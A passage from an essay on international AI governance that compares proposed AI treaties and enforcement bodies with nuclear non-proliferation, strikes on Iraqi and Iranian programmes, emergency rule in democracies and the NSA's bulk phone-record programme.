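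The American report on which Baruch based his plan also relied on "denaturing" uranium and plutonium. This meant mixing in another form of the same element so that the material could be used in power stations but not readily in bombs. Denaturing didn't work. Some AI proposals similarly rely on an unproven technology, tamper-resistant processors.

International ownership would make AI inspection easier, because any large data centre outside the Authority's control would be a violation. But Baruch also wanted the Authority to be "the world's leader" in atomic knowledge, so that it could recognise misuse. An AI authority designed the same way would have the most capable AI in the world. That AI could read people's messages and do the work of the authority's staff, which a plutonium plant could not, so the same design would concentrate far more power today.

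### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, and it never used them to stop the Soviet programme, although several generals and, for a time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured an attack. This might suggest that a country with a decisive weapon can be trusted to hold back.

The reasons Zaidi and Dafoe give are less reassuring. Voters were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. The army had shrunk too much to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe, which an attack would probably have provoked. Planners did not know where most of the targets were. They also had very few bombs, with only 13 at the end of 1947. Secrecy was so tight that a January 1946 war plan assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven. Officials also believed the Soviet Union was many years from building a bomb, so they saw no need to hurry.

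A few officials objected on principle, but the main restraints were ignorance, weakness and the need for other people's help. Even with the bomb, a government needed people to fly the aeroplanes, find the targets and occupy the country afterwards. An enforcer with superintelligence might do all of this with very few people, as described earlier, so its restraint would depend much more on its own wishes.

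### A treaty with two kinds of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required less than Baruch had proposed. It recognised as nuclear states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. It let them keep their weapons for the time being, but required them not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members agreed never to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

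The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and their powers are modest. They mainly check that the nuclear material a country has declared is still where it should be. They can't force their way into a building or punish anyone. The agency's board can refer a violation to the Security Council, where each of the five recognized nuclear powers has a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require those five to accept inspections, though each has volunteered some of its civilian plants.

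After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country chooses whether to accept it.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT lets a country leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". The draft AI treaty has a similar clause, but it requires a country to give up its large chip clusters before leaving. That rule would prevent a country from leaving the way North Korea did, if somebody could enforce it.

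*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Free Beacon, uses the four additional nuclear states as its main argument against a similar treaty for AI. This seems too harsh. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and more than fifty years later there are nine. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The article's stronger argument is that most American allies refrained from building the bomb because they expected the United States to defend them, so American power did more than the treaty. An AI regime would need to offer something comparable. The article argues that it probably could not, because cyberattacks are constant and no sane leader would give up good defences in the hope that somebody else would punish the attacker. However, the draft AI treaty lets countries keep using existing AI, so they would give up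 less.

Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the five nuclear states recognized by the NPT never kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed, and China is building more. The other countries had some leverage while the treaty was due to expire after 25 years unless its members extended it, but in 1995 the members made it permanent. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear state has joined it.

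The NPT has therefore bound its weaker members much more than its strongest ones. The two strongest, the United States and the Soviet Union, did bind each other for a while under a 1987 treaty, destroying 2,692 missiles and inspecting each other's bases. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The draft AI treaty would similarly require both of its founders to obey the ban and let each check the other. Other countries would have no vote, so their position would be more like that of the NPT's weaker members.

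Cheating might also remain attractive for longer with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious level at which more AI stops being useful.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that uses specific, unevenly distributed materials. Inspectors could count advanced chips much as they count fuel rods, but ideas are much harder to control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an argument by Toby Ord that even with security like that of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Nuclear states could withstand such leaks because a country that stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, whereas a better training algorithm makes every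 existing chip more useful.

### When inspection was not enough

The NPT has no military force to enforce it, so individual countries have decided when to use force. The UN Charter allows a state to use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments that bombed suspected nuclear programmes have had to argue that they were acting in self-defence or rely on an earlier authorisation.

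| Attack | Authority the attackers claimed | What inspectors knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on an Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Self-defence against a future bomb | They had found no violation |
| United States and allies on Iraq, 2003 | Security Council resolutions from 1990, 1991 and 2002 | They had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Self-defence, and for the United States the defence of Israel | Iran had broken its inspection duties, but they had no proof that it was building a bomb |
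| United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | For the United States, self-defence and the defence of Israel | They could no longer say where Iran's enriched uranium was |

When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel did neither. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Inspectors had been able to visit the reactor, but after the attack Iraq put far more effort into its secret programme, which they could not see.

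When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, weapons inspectors had been back in the country for less than four months and wanted more time. The American government argued that Iraq's violations of the 1991 ceasefire had revived the Security Council's 1990 permission to use force, but most of the Council disagreed. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

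The case for attacking Iran was better. Shortly before the war of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. That stockpile could theoretically supply up to ten bombs. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In a letter of 27 June from its Mission to the United Nations, the United States claimed collective self-defence and said that it had also advanced a vital national interest in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme.

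The bombing seems to have interrupted enrichment. Some months after the war, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said Iran wasn't actively enriching uranium, according to Castanet's *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*. But Iran also suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The agency had once known the size of Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram. By late February 2026 it could not say how large the stockpile was, what it contained or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026). American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva the day before that report. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

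The United States had begun with three nuclear sites, but eight months later it gave a much longer list of reasons for using force. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) reports that it again claimed self-defence and the defence of Israel. In the letter, Ambassador Waltz (2026) said that the failed talks had sought to curb Iran's missiles and protect its citizens as well as to end the nuclear threat. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* rejected the letter's legal argument.

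An interim agreement in June 2026 was supposed to bring the inspectors back (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). By 8 July the ceasefire was falling apart (Turse, *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles*). In mid-November Iran said it would keep inspectors out of the bombed sites until the war ended for good. A deputy foreign minister suspected that the requests for access were a way to find out how well American weapons had worked (Stephen, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). There was still no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb.

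Talks through mediators continued in late November, but Iran insisted on keeping its enriched uranium and President Trump called its terms unacceptable (The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war* (2026)). Trump also said the United States would "absolutely" hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, if strikes resumed, although it had seen no "real activity" there (Rai's *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (2026)).

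In all four cases, at least one attacker had nuclear weapons, and Israel was not even a member of the treaty. Nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested a weapon. A government that fears attack could reasonably conclude that it should finish its bomb quickly, and a government with a forbidden AI project might conclude the same about its project.

Some of this would be easier with AI. A lorry could carry Iran's 60%-enriched uranium to a tunnel, where it would be almost undetectable. Ten thousand chips would be much harder to move and would need power and cooling wherever they ran. But a trained model would be easier to hide than uranium, because its owner could keep copies in several countries, and bombing one data centre would not destroy them all.

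Iran's suspicion of nuclear inspectors would be harder to dismiss under the draft AI treaty, which gives the United States and China everything its inspectors collect. A country that those two might attack would be showing them where to strike. If it refused inspection, they could treat the refusal as evidence against it.

### Democracies under emergency rule

Governments often justify exceptional powers by promising that they will be temporary. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the estimate depends on the method of analysis.

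*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) is their own summary of the earlier version. They combined records of declared emergencies with ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, which showed 54 substantial declines or breakdowns of democracy. They then compared democracies with and without an emergency, allowing for differences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy later collapsed in 86% of cases.

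The 75% figure is a relative increase. If a democracy normally has a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise that to 3.5%. If the emergency lasted ten years, the chance over that period would rise from 18% to 30%.

The study can't show that emergencies cause all of the difference. Coups, riots and terrorism lead governments to declare emergencies, but they also damage democracy directly. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do so. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this problem by comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse.

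Counting declarations also misses governments that take exceptional powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a long series of presidential orders in India as undeclared rule by decree. But emergency powers need not harm democracy. In 2020 V-Dem, the research institute that collects the expert ratings, found 47 governments whose Covid-19 measures seemed unlikely to damage it and 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline.

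The study also measures whether democracy declined, which is slightly different from whether leaders gave up their emergency powers. In Turkey, for example, President Erdoğan used a state of emergency after a failed coup in 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency formally ended in July 2018, but parliament immediately wrote some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

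The estimate gives a rough check on the earlier calculation for AI, in which enforcement raised the yearly risk of a lasting power grab from 0.2% to 1%. An increase of 75% would raise it only to 0.35%. If enforcement also cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.4%, it would be worthwhile unless tyranny were more than four times as bad as the catastrophe. This supports enforcement, but not very strongly, because the leaders in the study needed soldiers and officials and had no AI to replace them. Their emergencies also took place within single countries, where voters could sometimes remove the government. However, an inspectorate that only counted chips would have much narrower powers than a president ruling by decree.

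### Fourteen years of telephone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. At first the president authorised the programme for 30 to 45 days at a time. From May 2006 a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, approved it about every 90 days.

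Before analysts could search the records for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then look up every number it had been in contact with, every number those had been in contact with, and one step further. If each number had contact with 100 others and there was no overlap, a single search would cover about a million numbers.

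The public knew nothing about this until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press in June 2013. The court had approved the programme for seven years, hearing only from government lawyers and never writing an opinion explaining why it was legal. It produced its first one that August. An independent oversight board had existed in law since 2007, but its first full-time chairman took office only days before the leaks.

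The board published its findings in January 2014. Its chairman told Congress that the board had seen no evidence of bad faith and that the known violations came mostly from the programme's size and complexity (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). But the board concluded that the law did not authorise the programme. It also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members disagreed.

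In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which kept the records with the telephone companies, required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search term, and limited searches to two steps out. If each number has 100 contacts, that limit cuts a search's reach from about a million numbers to about 10,000. The Act also let the court hear from independent lawyers and required the government to publish the court's important opinions or summaries of them. Bulk collection stopped that November, the NSA gave up the narrower programme in 2019, and the legal power behind it lapsed in 2020.

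The government gave up its power of bulk collection after about 14 years, but short expiry dates did little to speed this up. The court renewed its approval roughly 30 times between 2006 and early 2014, and Congress twice postponed the expiry of the underlying law. Medine says the government should have told the public in 2006 that it meant to use that law for bulk collection. Having its powers lapse every two years would put real pressure on an AI enforcer only if voters and the legislators renewing those powers knew how it was using them.

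The board could also ask how many plots the records had helped to stop. An AI enforcer would be harder to judge this way, because its main result would be the absence of a catastrophe. Its overseers would have to look for smaller results, such as hidden chip clusters found through interviews with researchers, and compare them with what ordinary sales records had already revealed.

The board needs protection too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its members, leaving it with too few to issue new reports as a board.

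Counting chips would intrude on people much less than collecting their phone records did. Scanning their conversations with chatbots would intrude more, because it would capture what they said. The decisive check on the collection of phone records was an employee who broke the rules to tell the public, and there might be no such employee if AI systems did the scanning.
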